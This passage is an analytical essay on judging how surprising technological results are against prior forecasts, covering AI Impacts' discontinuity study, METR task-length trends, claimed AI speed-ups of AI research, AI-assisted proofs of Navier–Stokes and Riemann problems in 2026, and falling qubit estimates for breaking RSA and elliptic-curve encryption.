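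One safeguard is to try several scales and report them all. AI Impacts did this for AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off much of the later interest in such networks. It tried the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and none of them put AlexNet more than ten years ahead. (It had only two years of earlier contest results from which to draw the trend.)

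### Ten events in 38 trends

AI Impacts investigated 38 trends (some summaries say 37), from the heights of buildings to the strength of chess programs. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years, spread over 20 of the trends. Many occurred in records so sparse or erratic that any trend line was a guess. The researchers therefore also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. Only ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century.

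The first nuclear weapons were one of the ten, about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic was another, 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the speed of a short message. These figures are large mainly because earlier progress had been slow. Nobody in 1944 thought physicists would need another 7,000 years, so a jump in years is not an estimate of how long people would otherwise have waited.

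The ten events also can't show how often such jumps happen in general. AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have leapt ahead, gathered from Facebook, Quora, a bounty on its website and Google image searches for abrupt graphs. Because it looked for technologies that might have jumped, its list overstates how common jumps are. About a third of the trends had a robust jump of more than a century, and AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The bound is loose partly because the researchers covered only a limited period of some trends and may have missed jumps outside it.

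Even a loose bound can be a useful forecast. On average, 1.4% of the new records in these trends were robust jumps of more than a century. If the rate is no higher in other fields, someone who knows nothing else about a field's next record should give such a jump at most a 1.4% chance. If the jump then happened, it would carry at least 6 bits of surprise.

Whether there was a jump at all often depends on the metric. Nuclear weapons did not clearly give more explosive energy per dollar. The telegraph doesn't stand out when measured by how much information people could send over what distance, and the first cable was so slow that a long enough message would have arrived sooner by ship. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure standing at the time. Penicillin did not put the decline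 in American syphilis deaths more than ten years ahead of the trend.

Anyone who chooses a metric after seeing the result can nearly always find a jump. AI Impacts excludes metrics constructed to contain a jump. Its example is weekly seltzer deliveries from one particular shop to Katja Grace's street, during the period when her household discovered that the shop was the cheapest.

### On the trend and still a surprise

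A result can fall exactly on its trend line and still surprise experts who didn't extend the line or extended it on the wrong scale. It's easy to use the wrong scale with percentage scores. Suppose a program scores 2% on a test, and its odds of answering a question correctly double every six months. Its score will be about 8% after one year and 57% after three, but extending the first year's gain in a straight line would predict only about 19% after three years.

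| Half-years from the start | Score if the odds keep doubling | Score if it keeps gaining two points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% |
| 7 | 72% | 16% |
| 9 | 91% | 20% |
| 10 | 95% | 22% |

The odds doubled every six months throughout, but a forecaster who saw the score rise from 2% to 4% and added two points every half-year would be very surprised by the 72%. She might then decide that progress had accelerated, and a year or two later, when the score rose only from 91% to 95%, that it had stalled. Todd found a similar mistake in his own forecasts for tests with low scores.

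A result can also be far above the trend even though well-informed people expected it. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast anyone could send a military payload across the ocean. Ships had held the record until then. Planes had been faster for years but couldn't fly far enough, so someone who followed their range could have seen the jump coming.

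For this reason "ahead of the trend" and "a surprise to experts" need separate evidence.

### Where the trend begins

A single straight line fitted to all land speed records shows no jump of more than ten years' progress, but several straight lines fitted to successive periods show four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. The choice between one line and several matters most when a field has recently changed pace, because the older records then no longer reflect the current rate of progress.

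METR first estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released since 2024. Suppose the best system can do one-hour tasks in January and six-hour tasks the following January. That is eighteen months of progress on the older trend, so the new system is six months early. On the newer trend it is nine months of progress, so the system is three months late.

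The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score, covers more than METR's coding tasks. *METR Time Horizons* notes that this index also began to rise roughly twice as fast in early 2024. If a model gains in one year what used to take two, it is a year ahead of the old trend but on schedule under the new one.

Someone can therefore make a result look early by starting the trend in 2020, or routine by starting it in 2024. Some methods limit this freedom. AI Impacts treats the first big jump as a departure from the old trend and generally recognises a faster trend only after a second consecutive jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a stricter method of fitting several curves to part of the data and seeing which best predicts the rest. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it tried,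 and attributed it to reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before answering).

Waiting for more data also helps. METR suggested in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported the idea. In January 2026, it used more tasks to revise its estimates for many models, and their growth trend looked slightly different (METR, 2026).

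AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is too long to be useful for AI, where jumps have to be measured in months. With task length doubling every three and a half months, a system ten years ahead of the trend would have to complete tasks about twenty billion times longer than expected.

### A speed-up that a model gave under 4%

A trend line assumes that progress will continue as before. Forecasters who think AI will speed up its own development need a model, which combines several trends with assumptions about how they affect one another. They can run the model many times with different assumptions and estimate an event's probability as the share of runs in which it happens.

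The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published forecasts from such a model in August 2026. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress at Anthropic was now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, a speed-up at least that large by November had been given less than a 4% chance. Taken at face value, that is more than 4.6 bits of surprise, or nearly five heads in a row.

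But Lifland and colleagues derived the 1.7 rather than measuring it. They combined METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled with METR's guess that AI caused "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. (Taking 80% of the extra speed gives 1.8 times, and 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 1.74.) The surprise therefore depends on two uncertain figures from one report.

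The doubling comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with the earlier rate and got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For its overall judgment, it used a wider range of 1.3 to 3. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

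The starting year is a problem here too. METR mainly compares against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Both findings can be true, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

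Outsiders can test some of this by redrawing METR's chart. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A one-off jump and a faster rate can look alike for a year and then diverge widely. METR's evidence counts against a jump with no change in rate, but a jump combined with faster growth remains possible.

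### How much surprise an uncertain measurement can carry

The simplest test is to repeat the comparison at both ends of METR's range. If Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues used 1.2 as a possible figure for May 2026, so a similar figure in November would hardly have surprised them. At the other end, a threefold acceleration would imply an AI-driven speed-up of around 2.5 times, which must have been less likely than 1.7 under the model. The surprise could be anything from very little to well over 4.6 bits.

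A forecaster can do better by asking how probable the *report* was, not how probable the speed-up was. Suppose she gives a 96% chance to a speed-up of about 1.2 times and a 4% chance to one of 1.7. Suppose also that investigators with rough data would report a figure like METR's half the time if the truth were 1.7, and a tenth of the time if it were 1.2. Then she should have given such a report an 11.6% chance, which makes it 3.1 bits of surprise. Reading it should raise her probability for the larger speed-up from 4% to 17%, so she should still think it more likely that the investigators had overestimated. To reach even odds, she would need a report 24 times as likely under the larger speed-up as under the smaller one.

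I invented those error rates, and METR may have evidence that distinguishes the two possibilities far better. But METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of 24.

The 4% is also the model's probability, and forecasters seldom trust a model completely. Suppose our forecaster thinks the model is 80% likely to be sound, and would give the speed-up a 30% chance if it isn't. Her own probability is then about 9%, or 3.4 bits. In their post, Lifland and colleagues reasonably look for where their model went wrong, but they have not reached a firm conclusion.

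Their revised dates show how much the choice of baseline still matters. They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. When they keep only the runs of their model that match a speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026, the median date is February 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. If such a system appears in November 2027, a reporter could use the same post to call it nine months late or more than half a year early.

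Comparisons with METR's figure must also use the right unit. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must speed up researchers by far more than two times to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute, so if compute grows as before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, researchers' work must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Since good ideas also get harder to find, she settles on roughly ten times.

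This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic employees reported, but their figure came from informal polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain. Still, by her argument, someone who forecast "AI will make researchers five times as productive by late 2026" may have been too cautious.

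### AI 2027 and real work

Lifland and colleagues also compared METR's figure for the speed-up with the timetable in AI 2027, and found the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Their own forecasts moved by more than five months. In August Kokotajlo had given the superhuman researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029, and in November all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

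A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail but doesn't give each step a probability, so a lead of five months can't be converted into bits of surprise. How far ahead a result appears also differs for each thing one compares with the scenario.

| Measure | Reality compared with AI 2027 |
|---|---|
| Overall pace, end of 2025 (Kokotajlo) | Somewhat slower |
| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 (Todd) | Higher, at about $65 billion against $38 billion |
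| Speed-up of research by AI, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Five months ahead |
| Length of real research tasks, autumn 2026 (Naam) | More than 100 times shorter |

The last row is part of Naam's broader objection to trends based on benchmarks. Testers need tasks with a clear right answer so they can score thousands of attempts automatically, and most work isn't like that. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff gave to AI. The systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

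Estimates from the benchmark trend were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR had expected some gap, because it measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. That would explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

These ratios look smaller when converted into time. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. That is a year and a half if each doubling takes three and a half months, or three years if it takes seven. If the gap between real work and the benchmarks stays constant, the benchmark trend gets the pace right but predicts each level too early. Naam replies that the gap is widening, because the length of real tasks has grown more slowly than either forecast. His evidence is only a short data series from a company whose staff choose which tasks to give the systems.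 If they give better systems harder or vaguer work, success rates would rise more slowly than ability does.

His data also come from OpenAI and Google, while METR studied Anthropic, which has published nothing as detailed. METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks and says it is less sure how the acceleration affects broader ones. So Anthropic's benchmark scores may well be rising twice as fast as before, even if AI does messy work at OpenAI and Google far less well than the graphs suggest. In that case, a forecast that benchmark scores would rise twice as fast could be right even though it would be badly wrong to have predicted that AI would be doing months of research unaided by now.

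## An AI case: the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026

Trend lines are little help with a famous unsolved problem, because a proof has no partial score to track from year to year. To judge whether the proof that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 came early, we need forecasts that people made beforehand. We also need to know exactly what OpenAI claims to have proved, since the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions.

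### The announcement

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, treating a fluid as continuous instead of tracking its molecules. People use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians have wanted to know for about ninety years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth under these equations, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. They call this a singularity, or blowup. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a blowup would show where the equations stop describing real fluids.

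In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named this problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of the seven.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a blowup that an unreleased model found. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches long and thin, speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite. The successful group had about 10,000 AI agents working at once and reached a proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta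 Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

### Four versions of the problem

The Institute's official description, by the Princeton mathematician Charles Fefferman (2022), offers four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | What the solver must prove | OpenAI's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited | None | Smooth flows always stay smooth | Not claimed |
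| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | Smooth flows always stay smooth | Not claimed |
| C | Unlimited | Smooth, fading with distance and time | At least one flow breaks down | Proved |
| D | A pattern that repeats in every direction | Smooth, fading with time | At least one flow breaks down | Proved |

If the proof is right, OpenAI has solved the official problem, and the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) says in its rules that it will evaluate an answer in either direction. But A and B remain open. A and C could both be true, if a fluid with no external force always stays smooth and only a carefully chosen force can make it lose that smoothness.

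Fefferman allowed the force deliberately, to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". It may look like a loophole, and Scientific American calls it the "often-ignored piece" of the problem, but he set strict conditions that rule out an infinitely strong force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, the Spanish mathematicians who developed this approach, had already produced a blowup in a related set of equations, but their force was too rough to meet conditions like these.

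Fefferman, who wrote the criteria for solving the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled it was solved. His response clearly answers the dispute over whether the result meets those criteria. If the proof is correct, a forecast that "AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem" therefore comes true, but a forecast that "somebody will show whether an undisturbed fluid can blow up" does not.

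### How far the checking has gone

A Lean check makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is equivalent to the original problem. For Navier–Stokes, this means comparing the code with each of Fefferman's conditions on the force, the energy and the smoothness of the flow. If one is missing, Lean could correctly verify a solution to an easier problem.

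Mathematical institutions have been careful. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, still refers to "claims" of a solution. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report, also says that the proof has yet to be verified with as much confidence as a later proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

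Formal acceptance will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules require that at least two years pass after a solution appears in a suitable publication and that mathematicians around the world generally accept it. So the Institute could not award the prize before autumn 2028, and OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

The result has several possible dates. The agents finished on 5 September 2026, the public heard on 8 September, and official recognition is at least two years away. The choice of date hardly matters for a forecast of 2054, but it can determine whether a forecast with a 2027 deadline was correct.

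### The dispute over credit

The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released results that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had obtained with help from several companies' AI models. They had found a blowup, with a smooth force, in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had heard about their progress and then turned to the same method.

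OpenAI acknowledges starting on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, which it later traced to this pair. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It had given all four versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, and its result on the Euler equations, unlike the pair's, needs no outside force. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. Outsiders can't determine whether the pair's data helped without OpenAI's training records.

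The dispute affects how we judge what the AI achieved, though not whether the proof is correct. Both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, which lacked only a way to keep the force smooth. OpenAI's staff also moved agents onto the problem, passed ideas between groups and gave the agents the Euler result to work from. A forecaster who imagined a machine inventing a new approach by itself had in mind a harder task than the one the agents completed.

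That fits Yudkowsky's argument that machines tend to master first the tasks whose difficulty people overestimate. OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems and solved only Navier–Stokes, for which two people had already found most of a route to a proof.

### The forecasts

Forecasts about "a Millennium problem" are much more common than forecasts about Navier–Stokes in particular. They are also the fairer comparison, because people would have reported a solution to any of the six open problems as a breakthrough. Suppose a forecaster had given each problem an independent 1% chance of being solved by AI by September 2026. A Navier–Stokes proof would then represent 6.6 bits of surprise, but the chance of at least one solution would have been 5.9%, or 4.1 bits.

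| Forecast | Made | What September 2026 implies |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers' median: about 2054 | December 2024 | About 28 years early; more than 1 bit |
| Demis Hassabis: a solution is near | January 2025 | Twenty months later; no probability to check |
| LEAP panel's median expert: 60% by 2040 | 2025 | At most 60%; at least 0.7 bits |
| Benjamin Todd: 7% by December 2027 | Before the result | At most 7%; at least 3.8 bits |

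Todd describes the survey milestone as AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem "like a Millennium problem". That wording could also cover other long-standing problems, so AI may have met it before September. Respondents to Grace's survey also estimated when a task would become feasible, and since OpenAI needed only a few days, this one had probably been feasible for some time. Both points make the survey's median slightly more wrong.

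The median forecast had also moved further from the actual date. In October 2023, researchers gave a median of 27 years, or about 2050. Fourteen months later, the median from a new sample was about 2054. Over the same period, researchers' forecast for AI that could do every task moved earlier. One milestone is weak evidence, but this looks like the habit Alexander suspected, of giving a similar number of years regardless of when the question is asked.

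As a rough estimate, if a respondent thought the chance was the same every year, an even chance over 29 years implies about a 4% chance by September 2026, or 4.6 bits. Someone who expected the chance to grow as AI improved would have given the first two years less than 4%.

LEAP asked its panel about AI solving a Millennium problem or substantially assisting in its solution. This condition is much easier to meet, which may explain part of the gap between the panel's date and the survey's. The credit dispute hardly affects whether it was met, since nobody denies that AI assisted.

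Even so, a forecast of 60% by 2040 is a weak test of whether a solution in 2026 came early. A panellist could have expected the solution in 2027 or in 2039 and given the same answer. If she thought the chance was the same each year, 60% over about fifteen years implies roughly 6% in the first year, or 4.1 bits of surprise. So "not until 2054" and "probably by 2040" can imply almost the same surprise about a solution in 2026, even though they sound far apart.

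**Todd.** His forecast is the most useful of the four because its deadline is so close to the result. It sets a minimum surprise of 3.8 bits, slightly less than that of four heads in a row, and we don't have to draw a curve. Todd calls the forecast "woefully off", but an event that he gave 7% should happen about one time in fourteen. He evidently treats the proof itself as the event. If a question required the Clay Institute to accept the proof, Navier–Stokes could not meet it by December 2027, and he would have been right to doubt it.

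Among the optimists, Hassabis gave neither a probability nor a date. If "near" meant a year or two, the result came on time, but people would probably also have called him right if it had come in 2025 or 2028. His own company did not produce the proof. Todd also names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt looks much better than Marcus now, but Todd picked him out after the event, so his success is weak evidence of how well such predictions do in general.

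### Why the verdicts differ so much

A reporter could use this record to write that the proof came 28 years early or that it came roughly when a leading AI executive had said it would. Both are defensible, but the first relies on a median, which gives little information about the near future, and the second relies on a statement too vague to be proved wrong.

The forecasts with probabilities give a narrower range. Todd's puts the surprise at 3.8 bits or more, and rough calculations give 4.6 bits for the survey and 4.1 for the panel. Both calculations assume a constant yearly chance, so they don't independently confirm Todd's figure. Still, "unlikely, perhaps one chance in 15 to 25" describes these forecasters' expectations better than either headline.

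A proof also became less surprising in the final week. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown on the six problems: "We didn't expect it to solve any." He said this after the event, and a company that wants to impress people has reason to stress its surprise. But OpenAI's decisions fit his account, since it began with roughly 100 agents and moved large numbers onto Navier–Stokes only after the model had unexpectedly solved the Euler problem. By then OpenAI considered Navier–Stokes the most promising of the problems it was trying, so its researchers would have been less surprised by a proof that weekend than on 1 September.

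Córdoba's reaction is harder to interpret. He told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock", although they knew the method better than almost anyone. They may have been shocked because they thought a smooth force was years away, or because they expected to find it themselves.

### The Riemann Hypothesis, ten weeks later

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof of another Millennium problem, the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He worked with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude and published the proof as a Lean library of 17 million lines.

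The report stands. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Their checks show what a thorough verification involves:

- The formal statement was already part of Mathlib, where experts in number theory had examined it.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file.
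- Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several checking programs, written in different languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

For Navier–Stokes, the first check needs the most human judgement. Experts had agreed on the wording before anyone had a proof to defend.

Nobody yet understands the whole argument. Alpöge said his work with Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages and that he was presenting the proof before mastering the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects that humans will have to work hard to understand the proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the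 Institute hadn't decided about the prize, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

The Riemann proof also makes the verdict on the earlier forecasts more secure. If somebody found a fatal flaw in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, AI would still have helped to solve a Millennium problem by November 2026, only ten weeks after that proof. The survey's median would still be off by about 28 years, and Todd's forecast would still carry at least 3.8 bits. The remaining doubt is whether "AI solved it" accurately describes a collaboration. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

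### How the first surprise changes the second

By November, the forecasts from 2024 and 2025 were no longer a good basis for judging how surprising another solution was, because anyone who believed the Navier–Stokes proof had a strong reason to think another was more likely.

Here is an example with invented figures. In August 2026 a forecaster thinks it 10% likely that AI is close to solving problems of this rank. If it is close, she gives a 40% chance that it will solve one within three months. If it isn't, she gives 1%. Overall, she gives a solution within three months a 4.9% chance, so the Navier–Stokes proof carries 4.4 bits of surprise for her.

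The proof should raise her probability that AI is close from 10% to 82%. Her chance of another solution in the next three months then rises to 33%, so a second solution would carry only 1.6 bits of surprise. Someone who kept using her August forecast would give the second solution 4.4 bits, like the first, and overstate the combined surprise by 2.7 bits.

These figures are for *any* of the five remaining problems. If she thought all five equally likely to be solved next, she would give the Riemann hypothesis about a 7% chance, or 3.9 bits. A writer can therefore make the second result look nearly as surprising as the first by naming the problem only after somebody has solved it.

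She might also have had reasons to think Riemann less likely than the others. Anthropic had already described an attempt in which Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis, though it found a lesser result. OpenAI's agents had also tried and failed in September, but that is weaker evidence because OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes before they had spent long on the other problems.

Some people had changed their expectations by then. On 24 October, four weeks before Alpöge's announcement, Todd wrote that AI was arguably already beyond human level at solving mathematical problems. This is a judgement about ability with no date attached, so it can't give an arrival percentile for Riemann. But someone who held that view in October had less reason to be surprised in November than a survey respondent from 2024. Treating the gap between the Riemann proof and the survey's 2054 median as a second failed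 forecast would count the same error twice.

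## A quantum case: the falling cost of breaking encryption

Forecasters had given dates and probabilities for the solution of a Millennium problem, so anyone could check the Navier–Stokes proof against them. In quantum computing, the main record of expert forecasts is about when a quantum computer will break a standard encryption key, but most announcements are about a better component or a lower estimate of how large a machine would be needed to break the key.

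### How a quantum computer would break a key

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both. A physical qubit is the device that holds it, such as a superconducting circuit or a single atom in a laser beam. Small disturbances constantly cause errors in physical qubits.

Engineers handle this with error correction. They spread one qubit's worth of information over many physical qubits, repeatedly check the group for errors, and correct those they find. The protected qubit is called a logical qubit. In the best-understood scheme, the surface code, physical qubits sit in a grid and interact only with their neighbours. Breaking a standard key this way takes more than a thousand physical qubits for each logical qubit in active use.

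Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, lets a quantum computer quickly solve two problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any practical time. One is finding the prime factors of a very large number, which would break the encryption system RSA. A common version, RSA-2048, uses numbers 2,048 binary digits long. Solving the other problem would break elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC), whose keys are often only 256 binary digits long. The computing resources Shor's algorithm needs depend mostly on key length, so Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, expects ECC to be broken a bit before RSA.

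### Demonstrations, estimates and breaks

A hardware demonstration shows what a machine can do now. Google's Willow chip stored a single logical qubit in surface codes of two sizes. In the larger code, which takes about a hundred physical qubits, the logical qubit survived more than twice as long as the best physical qubit, according to security consultant Marin Ivezic's 2026 review of the expert survey *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. Before such results, nobody could be sure that adding imperfect qubits would help in practice.

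A resource estimate is a calculation of how large a machine a task would require and how long the machine would have to run. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. The reduction came from calculation, and no machine of either size existed.

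Actually breaking encryption would mean recovering a key of the length people use. In spring 2026, Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* described Shor's algorithm as only a theoretical threat. The article covered new estimates from Google and from physicists at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who had founded a company, Oratomic, and noted that neither company had the hardware to break encryption.

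People easily mistake an estimate of what breaking encryption would take for a report that someone has broken it. Early in 2026 a group in Sydney sent Aaronson a draft with a title about "breaking RSA-2048" with 100,000 qubits. He told them to change the title because journalists would think the group had already done it.

### What each estimate assumes

Gidney's 2025 estimate keeps the hardware assumptions of the 2019 estimate: a grid of qubits with links only between neighbours, one error per thousand operations, and one round of error correction every microsecond. He saved qubits by adapting a 2024 method that does the arithmetic approximately, and by packing idle logical qubits more tightly. In his design, an idle logical qubit takes about 430 physical qubits, compared with 1,352 for an active one.

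He also let the machine run longer. The 2019 design uses 20 million qubits for 8 hours, or 160 million qubit-hours. Before rounding up, the 2025 design uses about 900,000 qubits for five days, or 107 million qubit-hours. The number of qubits fell by a factor of 22, but qubit-hours fell by only a third.

In *The Pinnacle Architecture*, the Sydney group (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) changed the hardware assumptions. They use codes that link some qubits to others further away, so 16 logical qubits fit in a block of 1,020 physical ones. They estimate that 94,000 physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in a month. On hardware a thousand times slower, which is typical of machines built from atoms, doing it in a month would take 9.5 million. Another researcher found a technical error in their first version and helped them correct it.

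The Caltech design is for such a machine. Its lasers can bring any two atoms together. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, describe a code that stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 atoms. The 10,000 in their title refers to very slow versions. Quanta Magazine reports that a machine with that many atoms would take about three years to break ECC and about a century to break RSA. Faster versions need more atoms, and Cain and colleagues call their figures for these versions preliminary.

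On the same day, Google announced an estimate for breaking ECC, to which Gidney contributed. Google withheld the full procedure but released a proof that it works. The proof doesn't reveal how, so outsiders can check the claim but can't look for ways to make the procedure more efficient.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Running time | Time per round of error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
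| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 1 microsecond |
| Gidney, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 1 microsecond |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | 94,000 | A month | 1 microsecond |
| Google, March 2026 (reported by Cain and colleagues) | ECC-256 | 500,000 | Tens of minutes | 1 microsecond |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | ECC-256 | 26,000 | 10 days | 1 millisecond |
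| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | 1 millisecond |

The two estimates of how many qubits it takes to break encryption, 20 million and, seven years later, 26,000, are for different keys, running times and machines, so the drop between them is not a like-for-like comparison.

The speed in the last two rows is a forecast. Cain and colleagues acknowledge that a recent experiment on a smaller system needed several milliseconds per round. At five milliseconds per round, the ten days would become fifty. Jeff Thompson, who runs a competing company, told Quanta Magazine that the Caltech group had made "aggressive assumptions" about speed.

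### Who expected the estimates to fall

Gidney stated the clearest expectation about future estimates at the end of his 2025 paper, where he wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the paper's physical assumptions. Nine months later, Webster and colleagues published an estimate below 100,000 qubits.

The Sydney group's result doesn't contradict Gidney's statement, which was conditional on his physical assumptions, because the group changed one of them by linking distant qubits. Webster and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that he had called such a reduction implausible for surface codes. He also gave no date or probability, so even a tenfold cut under his assumptions wouldn't have let us calculate the surprise in bits. In the same paragraph, he quoted a saying from cryptography that attacks always get better.

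Other experts described their expectations only afterwards. Aaronson wrote that he had already "baked in" further savings from better codes. Mikhail Lukin, a Harvard physicist who co-founded another atom-based company, told Quanta Magazine that the Caltech figures were broadly in line with what he and others had estimated. Neither gave an earlier number. Webster and colleagues cite a published 2025 estimate for atom-based machines of 19 million qubits for 5.6 days. In qubit-hours, the Caltech figure for RSA is about a tenth of that. Lukin may have had unpublished calculations in mind, but a reader with only the published record would conclude that the computing resources needed had dropped a good deal.

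In an April 2026 post, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein pointed to his 2023 slides, in which he had called it a common mistake to ignore advances in algorithms (Bernstein, 2026). The slides support his claim that he expected attacks to need fewer resources, but not that he expected a reduction of any particular size.

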